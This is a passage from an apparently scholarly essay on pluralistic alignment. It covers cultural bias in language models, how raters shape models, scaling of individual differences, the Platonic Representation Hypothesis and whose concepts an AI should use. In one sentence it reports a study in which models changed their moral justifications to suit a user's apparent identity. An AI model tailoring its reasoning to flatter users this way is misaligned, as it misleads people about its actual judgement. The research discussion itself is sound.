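Models' descriptions of a culture can also be compared with what its own people consider important about it. MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Authenticity*, used answers from people in nine countries and counted how often they mentioned each of eleven topics, such as food, customs and architecture. They then had three older models describe each country's culture 425 times and counted the same topics. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku matched people's answers less well for countries culturally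 further from the United States, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such trend.

The three models' errors also correlated at about 0.97, which MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues attribute to a cultural bias in how developers train models. But the format of the answers could explain much of the correlation. People wrote short answers, and about 45 per cent of their mentions concerned architecture and physical places. The models wrote long descriptions that covered most topics. A description that mentions all eleven topics equally gives architecture only 9 per cent of its mentions. Any model that writes this way will therefore make nearly the same error for every country, whatever it knows about the culture.

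Where a model is developed may matter too. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, report that Western models prioritize values such as autonomy, and Chinese models values such as harmony. They attribute this to the initial training and the later use of human feedback.

### How raters shape a model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of human feedback directly by having 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate an AI's responses to prompts about gender. Men judged the responses 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives judged them about 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants judged them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did.

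The researchers then trained separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Copies trained on women's ratings produced answers that were 3.5 points out of 100 less toxic than those from copies trained on men's. On emotional awareness, copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and copies trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants'.

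These scores need careful interpretation because another AI, GPT-4o-mini, gave them. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85 per cent of the time, but the experts were also relying on their own idea of emotional awareness. If conservatives and liberals mean somewhat different things by the term, a model could suit conservatives well and still score lower because the judge applies a more liberal concept. A simpler explanation is that conservatives and Black participants rated the original responses more generously, which left less for training to correct. The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour, but not that one group's ratings produce a better model.

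Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal about toxicity. Agreement within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Replacing one group's average with another's would therefore still not match the judgments of many members of the chosen group.

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for the majority's rating and 0.039 for using only responses on which all raters agreed. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information. However, averaging the ratings worked almost as well (0.229), even though it removes any record of who disagreed. The benefit may therefore come mainly from preserving how strongly people felt, which a majority vote discards. A larger fall in average toxicity also doesn't show that a model serves people with minority views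 better.

### From answers to representations

A model's survey answers leaning towards one country is only weak evidence about its representations, because surveys mostly measure what people value rather than which things they treat as alike. A model can rate abortion as more justifiable when answering for one country than for another, while representing abortion in the same way both times.

Naming a country in the prompt also tests what a model can predict about people there. A well-informed Norwegian could predict how most Japanese people would answer a survey without organising concepts as they do. Answers to prompts that name no country are better evidence of a model's default leaning, but even these may depend on small adjustments made in later training. Ali and colleagues kept a model's original parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones, which shifted its behaviour by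 several points. A developer could therefore make a model's answers more balanced without changing much of its underlying geometry.

MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues cite doubts about whether models have any consistent system of values for surveys to detect. Daryani and colleagues cite more reassuring evidence that rewording the questions barely changes the distribution of a model's answers, with correlations above 0.96. But many different internal arrangements could produce stable answers. The "representation vectors" in *Cultural Authenticity* don't settle this either, since they count topics in a model's writing rather than measure activity inside it.

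A model's representations may still lean the same way as its answers, because both depend on the text it learned from. Thompson and colleagues found that word meanings differ between languages even when programs learn them only from text. A model trained mostly on English may therefore place a word such as "impressed" where English speakers would, even when it answers in Italian.

A direct test would record a model's internal activity for a set of words, compute the distances between the resulting patterns, and compare these distances with similarity judgements from several countries. The AligNet experiments used this approach for pictures, but with a single pool of people. Each country would also need its own noise ceiling, since a model could score lower for one country only because the judgements there were noisier or more varied.

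## What could the target be built from?

AligNet's developers pooled a crowd's answers before training on them, so the method brings vision models closer to the crowd's pooled judgments. The same kind of data could be used to build other targets.

| Target | What the AI has to match | Data it needs | Whom it serves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average person | The mean of everyone's distances | A few answers from each of many people | People near the middle | It may describe nobody |
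| What everyone shares | Only the features or distances people have in common | Many people's answers about the same items | Everyone, where they agree | It gives no guidance where they don't |
| One individual | One person's distances | Thousands of answers from that person | That person | It can be badly wrong for others |
| A cultural group | The consensus within the group | Enough members, and a way to define the group | Typical members | It misses differences within the group |
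| A distribution or mixture | Many geometries, and how common each one is | Answers labelled by person | Potentially everyone | Someone must still decide which geometry applies |

### The average person

In the earlier example, Person 1 sorts animals by kind and puts robin–penguin, penguin–salmon and robin–salmon at distances of 1, 4 and 4. Person 2 sorts them by habitat and puts the same pairs at 4, 1 and 4. The averages are 2.5, 2.5 and 4.

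The average's score against Person 1 is the correlation between their distances, calculated from each distance's difference from the mean of 3. These differences are −0.5, −0.5 and +1 for the average, and −2, +1 and +1 for Person 1. Their products add up to 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and their squares add up to 1.5 for the average and 6 for Person 1, so the correlation is 1.5/√(1.5 × 6) = 0.5. The correlation with Person 2 is also 0.5. An AI that copied Person 1 exactly would score 1 with Person 1 and −0.5 with Person 2, a mean of 0.25. The average scores higher, with a mean of 0.5, even though it places the penguin equally far from the robin and the salmon, which neither person believes.

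This would happen with other numbers too. Nili and colleagues prove that, once everyone's distances are on a common scale, the average has the highest possible mean correlation with the individuals. A benchmark that scores models by their mean correlation with individuals will therefore favour the average, whether people broadly agree or fall into opposed camps.

The advantage disappears when an experimenter instead asks for the odd one out. Person 1 picks the salmon and Person 2 picks the robin. The two animals tie in the average, so an AI built on it will agree with one person and disagree with the other, which is no better than copying Person 1.

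Still, the average is a reasonable compromise for a developer who can build only one geometry. It correlates at least 0.5 with each person's geometry, while a copy of one person's geometry correlates −0.5 with the other's.

### Only the shared part, or only one person

A developer could avoid inventing a compromise by keeping only what people have in common. Both people put the robin and the salmon 4 apart, so the target would include that distance and leave out the other two. But a trained model has to represent the penguin somehow. If the target doesn't specify where it belongs, its position will depend on the model's other training data, which also came from particular people. Leaving out disputed cases can also lose useful information, as it did in the experiment by Ali and colleagues.

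Copying one individual solves these problems for that individual, but it takes a lot of data. Even the colours that Kawakita and colleagues used would take thousands of judgements from each person, and no one could make enough judgements to cover a set as large as the odd-one-out objects. An individual target is therefore practical only if most of its structure can come from other people's answers.

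### Shared dimensions with personal weights

Individual-differences scaling borrows structure in this way. Carroll and Chang (1970), in *Analysis of individual differences in multidimensional scaling*, assumed that everyone uses the same dimensions but gives them different weights. (The Psychometric Society credits the underlying model to Horan, who proposed it a year earlier.) If x_ir is the position of item i on dimension r, and w_kr is the weight that person k gives to that dimension, the distance between items i and j for that person is

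d_ijk = √( Σ_r w_kr (x_ir − x_jr)² )

Two dimensions are enough to describe the three animals. Kind is 0 for a bird and 1 for a fish, and habitat is 0 for land and 1 for water. The robin is (0, 0), the penguin (0, 1) and the salmon (1, 1). Person 1 gives kind a weight of 16 and habitat a weight of 1, and Person 2 does the reverse.

| Pair | Person 1 (16 and 1) | Person 2 (1 and 16) | Equal weights (8.5 and 8.5) |
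|---|---|---|---|
| robin–penguin | 1 | 4 | 2.9 |
| penguin–salmon | 4 | 1 | 2.9 |
| robin–salmon | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

For example, the robin and the salmon differ on both dimensions, so their distance is √(16 + 1), or about 4.1. Two weights reproduce each person's distances almost exactly. The last column shows the average of the weights, which gives much the same compromise as averaging the distances. Someone with these average weights would care equally about kind and habitat, which is possible, but neither of these people thinks that way.

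The weights also predict answers that nobody has given. A puffin is a bird that lives at sea, so it shares the penguin's position at (0, 1). The model predicts that Person 1 will group it with the robin and Person 2 with the salmon. But this only works if the shared dimensions include whatever the person cares about. Someone who sorts animals by whether they are good to eat would need a third dimension, because no weighting of kind and habitat can represent edibility.

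### How many answers does a new person have to give?

Early scaling methods needed many judgements from each person. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, tested how well a few of a person's judgements can predict the rest, using ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. Most of the raters had judged faces, artworks, photographs or jokes. Higashi trained a network to summarise a new person in four numbers from a small sample of their judgements, then used those numbers to predict their other judgements.

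Predictions of how attractive a person would find faces had a correlation of 0.590 with their actual ratings when based on the average rater, and 0.622 after adding 20 of the person's own ratings. When people chose the odd one out of three faces, 20 answers from each person raised accuracy from 58.8 to 65.0 per cent. For artworks, 100 ratings raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.55. The gains for faces are modest, but giving the ratings or answers took each person only a few minutes.

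Higashi also asked whether people differ only in how much a dimension matters to them, or whether some prefer the opposite end from most. For faces, differences in how much each dimension mattered were enough to explain the variation. For artworks, the main dimension ran from abstract to figurative, and 28 per cent of raters leaned the opposite way from the average. A target built from the average would get their preference on that dimension backwards.

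That percentage varies between studies. When 129 students in Japan and China rated some of the same artworks, far fewer went against their group's average. By a stricter measure, which counts only people whose weights oppose the average overall, the share was 3.1 per cent instead of 9.6 per cent. Higashi can't say whether culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale explains the difference.

Most of these datasets record what people like, and only the face comparisons record what people consider similar. None covers abstract words, so it is an open question whether 20 answers could recover someone's concept of fairness.

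### Groups defined by agreement

Building a target for a group requires a way to find the group's shared view. Cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists introduced in 1986, does this without knowing the right answers beforehand. It jointly estimates the group's shared answers and how well each person knows them.

Suppose Alice's and Bob's answers correlate at 0.72, Alice's and Carol's at 0.45, and Bob's and Carol's at 0.40. If only a shared consensus links their answers, each correlation is the product of the two people's correlations with that consensus. Multiplying 0.72 by 0.45 and dividing by 0.40 gives 0.81, the square of Alice's correlation with the consensus. Her correlation is therefore 0.9, Bob's is 0.8 and Carol's is 0.5. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, calls this correlation "cultural competence" and defines the consensus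 as an average of people's answers weighted by it.

"Competence" is misleading if Carol understands the question but has a different concept. The theory can sometimes detect this. For example, Person 1's and Person 2's answers have a correlation of −0.5. The product of two positive competence scores can't be negative, so a single consensus can't account for both people's answers.

*Cultural alignment of machine-vision representations* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2022) extended the theory to allow several consensuses and connected it to a vision model. The original theory stores a separate answer for every question, so it cannot predict the consensus rating of a new face. The extended model instead describes each face by 512 features from a pretrained network and gives each group its own weights for them. A group's consensus rating of a face is the weighted sum of its features. The model also accounts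 for difficult questions, unreliable raters, and people who habitually use only one end of the scale.

They fitted this model to more than a million ratings of artificial faces on 34 traits. Allowing several groups improved predictions for every trait, and the improvement was large for whether a face "looks like you". A single consensus makes little sense for that question, because people who look different should give different answers.

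*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023), a larger study, added judgements of jokes, leaders, risks and healthy food. Its model explained 33 per cent of the variation on items not used to fit it when limited to one consensus, and 41 per cent when allowed several. A single consensus was not the best fit for any of the 40 datasets, although in 23 of them at least half the people belonged to one group.

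These "cultures" are clusters of people who answer alike, and they need not correspond to countries or communities. The model sorts people separately for each trait, so two people could share a culture for trustworthiness but not for intelligence. The number of clusters is also unreliable. The 2022 study found between 4 and 29 per trait, while the 2023 study found an average of about five, even though most of its datasets covered the same face traits. One possible reason is that the model, like the one Marti and colleagues used, has to divide people into separate groups even if their answers vary continuously. Higashi found this kind of variation in preferences for art, with no gap between the majority and those who disagreed.

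### Small additions to a shared model

Engineers can keep one large network for everybody and add a small set of parameters, called an adapter, for each person or group. The group weights that Gürkan and Suchow fitted are a simple group adapter. They change only how the model turns its features into a rating, not the model's geometry.

In *A View From Somewhere*, Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023) built personal adapters that do change the geometry. They collected 638,180 odd-one-out judgements of faces from 1,645 people and trained a network to describe each face on 22 dimensions, many of them related to age, gender, ethnicity or hair. Each person has a mask of 22 numbers between 0 and 1, which turns down the dimensions that matter less to that person before the model compares two faces. The method is close to individual-differences scaling, with a neural network supplying the shared dimensions.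 In one version, they froze the network and trained only the masks.

On new faces, this version predicted 61.7 per cent of choices. When the researchers randomly swapped the masks between people, accuracy fell to 52.8 per cent. The drop shows that people are not interchangeable, but it overstates the benefit of personal masks, because the wrong mask can be worse than none. Higashi's analysis of the same dataset provides a fairer comparison, in which a personal model predicted 62.9 per cent of choices about unseen faces and a population model predicted 57.4 per cent.

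The two studies' results conflict on whether personal differences follow demographic lines. Andrews and colleagues could infer people's nationality and ancestry from their masks, scoring 86 to 88 per cent where guessing would score 50. Higashi could hardly recover ancestry, race, sex or age. Andrews and colleagues included only people who had given at least 200 judgements and described each with 22 numbers, whereas Higashi used only four per person, so nationality may show only in the finer detail. Either way, a person's own answers are a better basis for an adapter than their nationality. A person's language also predicted little in the ratings that Fu and colleagues collected.

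A collection of personal adapters is a distribution of geometries. Suppose half of all users sort animals by kind and half by habitat, and each user follows their own rule 88 per cent of the time, the rate at which people repeated their answers in the study by Marti and colleagues. After one answer that fits sorting by kind, the probability that a new user sorts this way rises from 50 to 88 per cent. After two such answers, it is 0.88²/(0.88² + 0.12²), or about 98 per cent. The system could then predict that the user will group the puffin with the robin. AligNet can't do this because its training pools the answers.

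An adapter that masks dimensions can only turn down those the shared network already has. If the network never learned to distinguish two warblers because few people do, a mask can't add the distinction for a birdwatcher. A distribution also doesn't determine which geometry to use when one decision affects people whose concepts differ.

### Would capable systems converge anyway?

All this effort would be unnecessary if capable systems came to organise concepts the same way regardless of who supplied the data. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and capable models recover the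 world that casts them.

The argument starts from an idealised world in which a model learns which observations tend to occur close together. A common form of training makes the similarity of two observations a and b approach

log( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ) + constant

Two observations that occur together four times as often as chance would predict get a similarity of log 4, and unrelated ones get log 1, which is 0. If pictures and sentences both record every event, one for one, the probabilities of occurring together are the same for both. A model of pictures and a model of sentences should therefore arrive at the same similarities. Huh and colleagues add that few representations can serve many tasks at once, that larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and that networks tend towards simple solutions.

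*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones were more alike. It also compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, by counting how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, at most about 1.6 of the ten, compared with 0.1 of the ten by chance. The similarities between colours that models learned from text, and those learned from images, also resembled the similarities people see.

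Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is a strong or a weak result. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out a further gap between theory and evidence. The idealised argument implies that the distances themselves should agree, but counting neighbours ignores how far away they are.

Later tests have weakened the case for agreement on distances. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger models can score higher by chance, because they have more dimensions and more layers to search for a match. They estimated this effect by shuffling which caption went with which picture. Correcting for it lowered the correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The neighbour score kept its correlation of about 0.85, so they conclude that models are converging on which things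 are neighbours but not on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise finds that the trend weakens as the test requires closer agreement on distances.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that vision and language models agree even on which items are neighbours. Among only 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. With more items, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When the researchers enlarged the set to 15 million items, the score for agreement between vision and language models on ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between vision and language models remained stable only when the researchers counted the nearest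 1 per cent of items, which is 150,000 neighbours in the largest set. Newer language models also stopped following the earlier trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) defends the hypothesis, arguing that alignment depends on the descriptions a model learns from. A text model that learned from several descriptions of each of 2.24 million images had an alignment score of 0.107 with a vision model, while one that learned from only the original captions of 50 million images scored 0.056. But Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions stopped helping after 100 to 250 words. And if alignment does depend on the descriptions, someone still has to choose what to describe.

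The evidence so far supports convergence on broad categories, which would separate animals from tools but wouldn't settle whether a penguin belongs nearer to a robin or a salmon. Full convergence might not settle it either. A complete model would include both the fact that a penguin is a bird and the fact that it lives by the sea, but how much each should count depends on what a person is doing. The world could therefore fix the dimensions in an individual-differences scaling model without fixing the weight a person gives each one.

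Studies of people provide evidence both against and for the hypothesis. People are capable learners who live in the same world, yet Marti and colleagues found that they hold several versions of concepts as ordinary as "finch". But blind and sighted people judge the similarity of most verbs in much the same way, which suggests that different sources of information can lead to similar structures.

### From penguins to fairness

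Huh and colleagues acknowledge that abstract ideas are difficult for their hypothesis. "I believe in the freedom of speech" is easy to write, but it is hard to see how a picture could convey it. A photograph and a caption can both record a penguin because a penguin was there, but it is less clear what a model would be recovering when it learns a concept like fairness.

A moral realist, who thinks some moral claims are true whatever anybody believes, could reply that fairness is part of reality too. But the mathematical argument is about which observations occur together, and a model's observations of fairness are mostly records of what people say and do. Models that converged on those records would agree about how people use the word. They would represent Ana's view that pay should follow hours worked, Ben's view that it should be equal, and how common each view is in the text. That knowledge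 is useful, but it doesn't show which of them is right. Huh and colleagues similarly predict that larger models will reflect the biases in their data more accurately, without removing them.

Research on moral judgement gives some reason to doubt that convergence would produce concepts a community accepts. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 open models in six languages and found that their moral judgements differed substantially between languages. Their reasoning varied less, but it only partly matched the norms of the communities that speak those languages.

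*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that researchers can read broad moral concerns, such as fairness and loyalty, from a model's internal activity. It also cites a study in which models changed their moral justifications to suit the user's apparent identity. So a model can have a stable internal distinction between fairness and loyalty and still apply "fair" differently for different users.

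### Brain scans, judgements or text?

Brain scans seem the most direct source for a target meant to match human representations, but they cover very few people. *Natural scenes reveal diverse representations of 2D and 3D body pose* uses scans of the same eight people as much other vision research. *Modeling short visual events through the BOLD moments video fMRI dataset* covers ten people. Nili and colleagues' software requires at least 12 for its standard test of whether a result holds in the wider population. Neither dataset meets that minimum, and describing how a population varies would take even more people.

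Larger collections are possible. Scotti and colleagues needed only one hour of scanning from a new person, so a thousand people would take a thousand hours, three to four times the total for eight people who each spend 30 to 40 hours in the scanner. But a scan this short only fits the new person to a space built from other people's brains, so it could easily miss features that the space lacks.

Developers would still have to choose between scans and similarity judgements, because the two differ in how sharply they separate humans from other animals, and the data don't show which an AI should follow. For most uses the judgements seem preferable, because they are closer to the distinctions people act on and because people can inspect and correct them. Scans are more useful as a check. If dimensions learned from judgements also predict brain activity in people who made none of those judgements,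 the dimensions are less likely to be an artefact of the questions.

Text covers more people, languages and abstract ideas than either of the other two sources. But it overrepresents people who write a lot, and it rarely comes with a reliable record of who wrote what. A model can learn from text that people use "fair" in two ways, but it gets little information about what else a person who uses the word in one of those ways tends to believe.

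Judgements labelled by person fill that gap, and collecting them takes little extra work. Andrews and colleagues note that their method needs only a record of which person gave each answer. A developer who keeps that record can later build any of the five targets, whereas individual judgements can't be recovered from pooled answers. The record also carries a risk to the people in it. Higashi published the code and overall results but withheld the numbers describing each rater, because employers or governments could misuse them in hiring or surveillance.

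## What does value pluralism require of the choice?

A developer who could build any of these targets would still have to decide what the AI should do with the concepts it learns. That decision is hardest under value pluralism, the view that several values or value systems are legitimate and cannot all be reduced to one. If this view is right, Ana and Ben may each have a defensible concept of fairness, and more data about them won't show whose concept an AI should use.

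### Understanding without endorsement

An AI can represent how people conceive of something without adopting their values. Suppose some people see an insult to their family as similar to a physical injury, because both damage a person's honour, while others see it as similar to bad manners. An AI that has learned both views can explain to a bride why her uncle won't come to the wedding after a joke about his late father, without agreeing with him or helping him take revenge.

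A system that aims only to understand people has little need to choose between their concepts. It can learn as many concepts of honour or harm as the data allow. It has to choose when it acts, because an assistant deciding whether a request is harmful must apply some concept of harm. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, likewise separate learning what people believe from deciding how to act on it. They argue that a model that estimates public opinion should represent each view in proportion to how many people hold it, but that a tool for public debate might deliberately give neglected arguments more room.

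Asking a model how people in a country would answer only tests what it knows about them. Training it to prefer their answers changes what it recommends, and can lead it to endorse views it previously only understood.

### Why facts about brains don't settle whose concepts should govern

Suppose scans and questionnaires showed that 70 per cent of people place insults closer to assault than to bad manners. A developer who concluded from this that an AI should treat insults as a kind of assault would also be assuming that the majority's concept ought to govern. No scan can establish that assumption, because it is about whose concepts should have authority.

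Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that studying what people do or believe isn't enough to work out what an AI ought to do, since people could be mistaken. Even unanimity wouldn't be enough, since scans of slaveholders might have revealed a highly consistent concept of a person that left out the people they enslaved. Gabriel notes that people at the time accepted many serious injustices, and warns against tying AI too closely to present morality for the same reason.

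Gabriel doubts that any existing moral theory captures the whole truth, and argues against building even a true one into AI. The argument draws on the philosopher John Rawls. Reasonable people would continue to disagree about the theory, because evidence and argument alone would not persuade them all, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on everyone who had reasonably rejected it. This argument assumes that disagreement will persist, but not that value pluralism is true. It also assumes that people are free and equal, which is itself a value, and someone who rejected that value would have no reason to prefer a fair procedure to the right answer.

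Facts about concepts still matter because they can show that an average describes nobody, or that people who seem to agree are only using the same word. Gabriel describes a review of 84 ethical codes for AI, which found that the codes converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed substantially over what the principles meant and to whom they applied.

### Three ways for an AI to be pluralistic

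Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to serve people whose values differ, instead of one averaged person. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three forms of it, all in terms of a model's answers:

- **Overton pluralism** means presenting every reasonable answer to a question. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time.)
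- **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a specified perspective, such as a moral theory or a culture.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Suppose Ana worked 20 hours and Ben 10, and someone asks how to divide their £900 bonus. An Overton-pluralistic model would explain the arguments for giving Ana £600 and for giving her £450. A steerable model told that "fair" means "in proportion to hours" would answer £600. If 70 per cent of the population favoured that division, a distributionally pluralistic model would give it in 70 per cent of its replies. This last form is useful for simulating a survey but odd for advising Ana, because the answer she got would depend on chance.

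The three forms of pluralism require different things of a model's representations. Overton pluralism requires the model to represent the two concepts of fairness separately, because a blend would suit neither Ana nor Ben. The model doesn't need information about who holds each concept or how common it is.

Steering requires more, because the model has to apply the chosen concept to cases nobody has described to it. Changing a few words in the answer isn't enough if the model still groups cases the same way. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how language models make decisions on behalf of organisations. In one domain, the models' final decisions were about equally accurate, even though the models differed widely in how closely their decision process followed the intended policy. Checking answers is therefore an incomplete test.

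As with AligNet, a model can match the distribution of people's answers to each question without representing which answers the same person would give. Suppose half of a population always divides things equally and half always divides them by effort, and a survey asks about a bonus and then about an inheritance. A model that picks one of the two rules at random for each question matches the population on both, but half of its simulated respondents combine the rules, which no one in the population does.

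Some decisions about the model's behaviour remain, whatever the model represents. Someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly chosen range produces false balance. Someone also has to decide which perspectives users may select, since a model that can adopt any view can adopt a hateful one. A model that matches a population's opinions will repeat the harmful ones as often as people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues also ask which population a general assistant such as ChatGPT would match.

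### Training on a country's values

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tried to give models the values of particular countries. They started from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They kept only questions about what people ought to do and selected 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of sex, age and education. Language models then turned each person's survey answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fitted the person's values and one that didn't, producing about 500,000 examples.

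They then trained a separate copy of a small model, Llama 3.1, for each of five countries. They tested the copies on 900 dilemmas based on a different study, which had scored countries on nine cultural dimensions, such as how much people plan for the future. Another AI scored the replies on the same scales. Training reduced the average gap between the model's scores and the country's real scores by 15.7 per cent (Japan) to 27.7 per cent (India). Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced the gap by at most 6.3 per cent.

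People noticed the difference too. Among 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan, those who compared the trained model with the original judged the trained model's reply more typical of their country with a probability of 0.66. The probability was 0.72 in India and 0.71 in Japan, but 0.58 in Brazil, which is not significantly above chance. Agarwal and colleagues chose the dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most for this comparison, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary questions.

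The trained copies reproduced only about 18 per cent of the variation between countries. Errors can still fall for every country. Suppose two countries score 3 and 4 on some dimension and the original model scores 6. If training moves the first country's copy to 5 and the second's to 5.2, the errors fall by 33 and 40 per cent, but the copies are only 0.2 apart when the countries are 1 apart. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general shift that would suit several countries. Scoring the Indian copy against Japan's values would show how much of its improvement is specific to India.

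The data were not the main obstacle. A simple program could identify which of five countries a person was from 78 per cent of the time using the generated examples, and 89 per cent of the time using the original survey answers. A different training method also kept more of the variation, about 30 per cent of it.

### Simulating a population without training

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates a country's opinions without training a model on any survey answers. For each question, a language model picks the relevant characteristics from a list of age and gender, education, religion and ethnicity. The method combines these characteristics into groups and has a model write several perspectives for each group. It then predicts how someone with each perspective would answer and averages the predictions.

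They tested this on 28,763 country-question pairs. Compared with Modular Pluralism, an earlier system that combines models trained on text from different communities, it reduced the distance between predicted and real opinions by 8.4 to 26.4 per cent, depending on the model and question set.

The simulated groups may not resemble real ones. If they did, weighting each group by its share of the population should work best, but equal weights worked slightly better. Wu and colleagues found that predictions were less accurate for groups with larger weights, which helps explain this result. The weights are also rough, because the method assumes that characteristics are independent. If half of a country is over 50 and half has a degree, the method estimates that 25 per cent of people are graduates over 50, even if few people of that generation went to university.

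### Agreement is not diversity

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, asked whether AI agents that each represent a culture differ as much as the cultures do. They told five copies of a model to answer as people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, and gave them 223 questions from the World Values Survey. They repeated this with 18 models. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average difference between the five countries' majority answers was 44.07. For the most varied set of agents, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 36.12.

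Agreement with the countries' answers was almost uncorrelated with diversity (−0.12), though 18 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. Agents can be equally close to the answers of the cultures they represent and still differ from each other by very different amounts. Suppose two cultures answer 3 and 7 on a ten-point scale. If their agents both answer 5, each is 2 points off. If the agents answer 1 and 9, each is again 2 points off. A measure of agreement gives both pairs the same score, even though the first pair removes the difference between the cultures and the second doubles it.

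Letting agents see each other's answers reduced diversity by a further 1.27 points on average after one round. Xu and colleagues represent each country in the human benchmark by its most common answer to each question, so a set of agents could match the benchmark perfectly and still leave out every minority view in all five countries.

### What researchers measure

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics available by 14 October 2026. Only 29 specified both a form of pluralism and a real group of people to compare a model with. The table counts what these works tested, so some appear more than once.

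| Form of pluralism | Whole population | Countries and regions | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

Researchers have begun to train models to present several views, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does with a single small model. But no work that met the survey's criteria examined which views members of a particular country or subgroup consider reasonable. The general public could therefore rate a model's list of views on arranged marriage highly even if it omits a position that many people in arranged marriages hold.

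Wu and Bodhwani also point out that matching people's answers doesn't show that a model has recovered their reasons. Ana and Ben, for example, gave the same answer for different reasons when their hours were equal.

### Averages, minorities and harmful norms

A model that gives every user the typical answer for their country will often be wrong about the user. If 60 per cent of people in a country put family duty before personal ambition, a model that answers everyone there as if they did will be wrong about four in ten. The evaluators in the PLURAL study were asked which reply was typical of their country, so their answers don't show that they wanted such replies themselves. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the line between representing a culture and stereotyping it is unclear.

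Individual answers are a better guide than demographic groups. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, had a language model write a short summary of each person's values from a sample of their judgements. The summaries kept more than 70 per cent of the sample's power to predict the person's other judgements. Grouping people by their summaries also predicted judgements far better than using the same number of demographic groups. A user can read and correct such a summary, which isn't possible with a position in a neural network's space.

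Minorities within a group can disappear from its overall results. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another, equally large, choose option A. A model that reverses the two figures is badly wrong about both groups but exactly right about the whole population, where half choose A. Testing each group separately would reveal the error, but requires enough people from each. A national survey of 1,200 people would include about 60 from a minority that makes up 5 per cent of the population. Dividing those 60 by sex and four age bands leaves seven or eight people in each subgroup. PLURAL's sample of 100 people per country would include about five members of that minority.

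Some norms harm members of the group that holds them. Agarwal and colleagues state that PLURAL reproduces survey answers as they are, so if a respondent thought men had more right to a job than women, the data contain replies that defend this view. The models they trained barely moved towards their countries' real scores on equality between the sexes, perhaps because earlier safety training limited the change. Agarwal and colleagues ask whether closer agreement with those scores would represent the countries faithfully or reproduce a harmful bias.

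An assistant can understand a concept without endorsing it, which resolves part of this problem. Suppose a woman asks for advice because her relatives think her job dishonours them. The assistant needs to understand their concept of honour to give her useful advice about how to talk to them, but it can still help her keep the job. A developer who trained the assistant to share the group's majority view would be siding with her relatives against her, even though she belongs to the group as much as they do.

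Personal concepts cause a different difficulty when people have to settle a dispute. If Ana and Ben each have an assistant that uses "fair" as its owner does, Ana's will tell her that £600 is fair and Ben's will tell him that £450 is. Ana and Ben will become more confident without getting any closer to agreement. A shared assistant could avoid the word, explain that one of them means equal shares and the other means pay for hours worked, and ask which rule they would accept for this bonus and the next. They can do this without adopting the same concept of fairness, but they need a common vocabulary for describing the options and, eventually, a single rule.

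### Who should decide?

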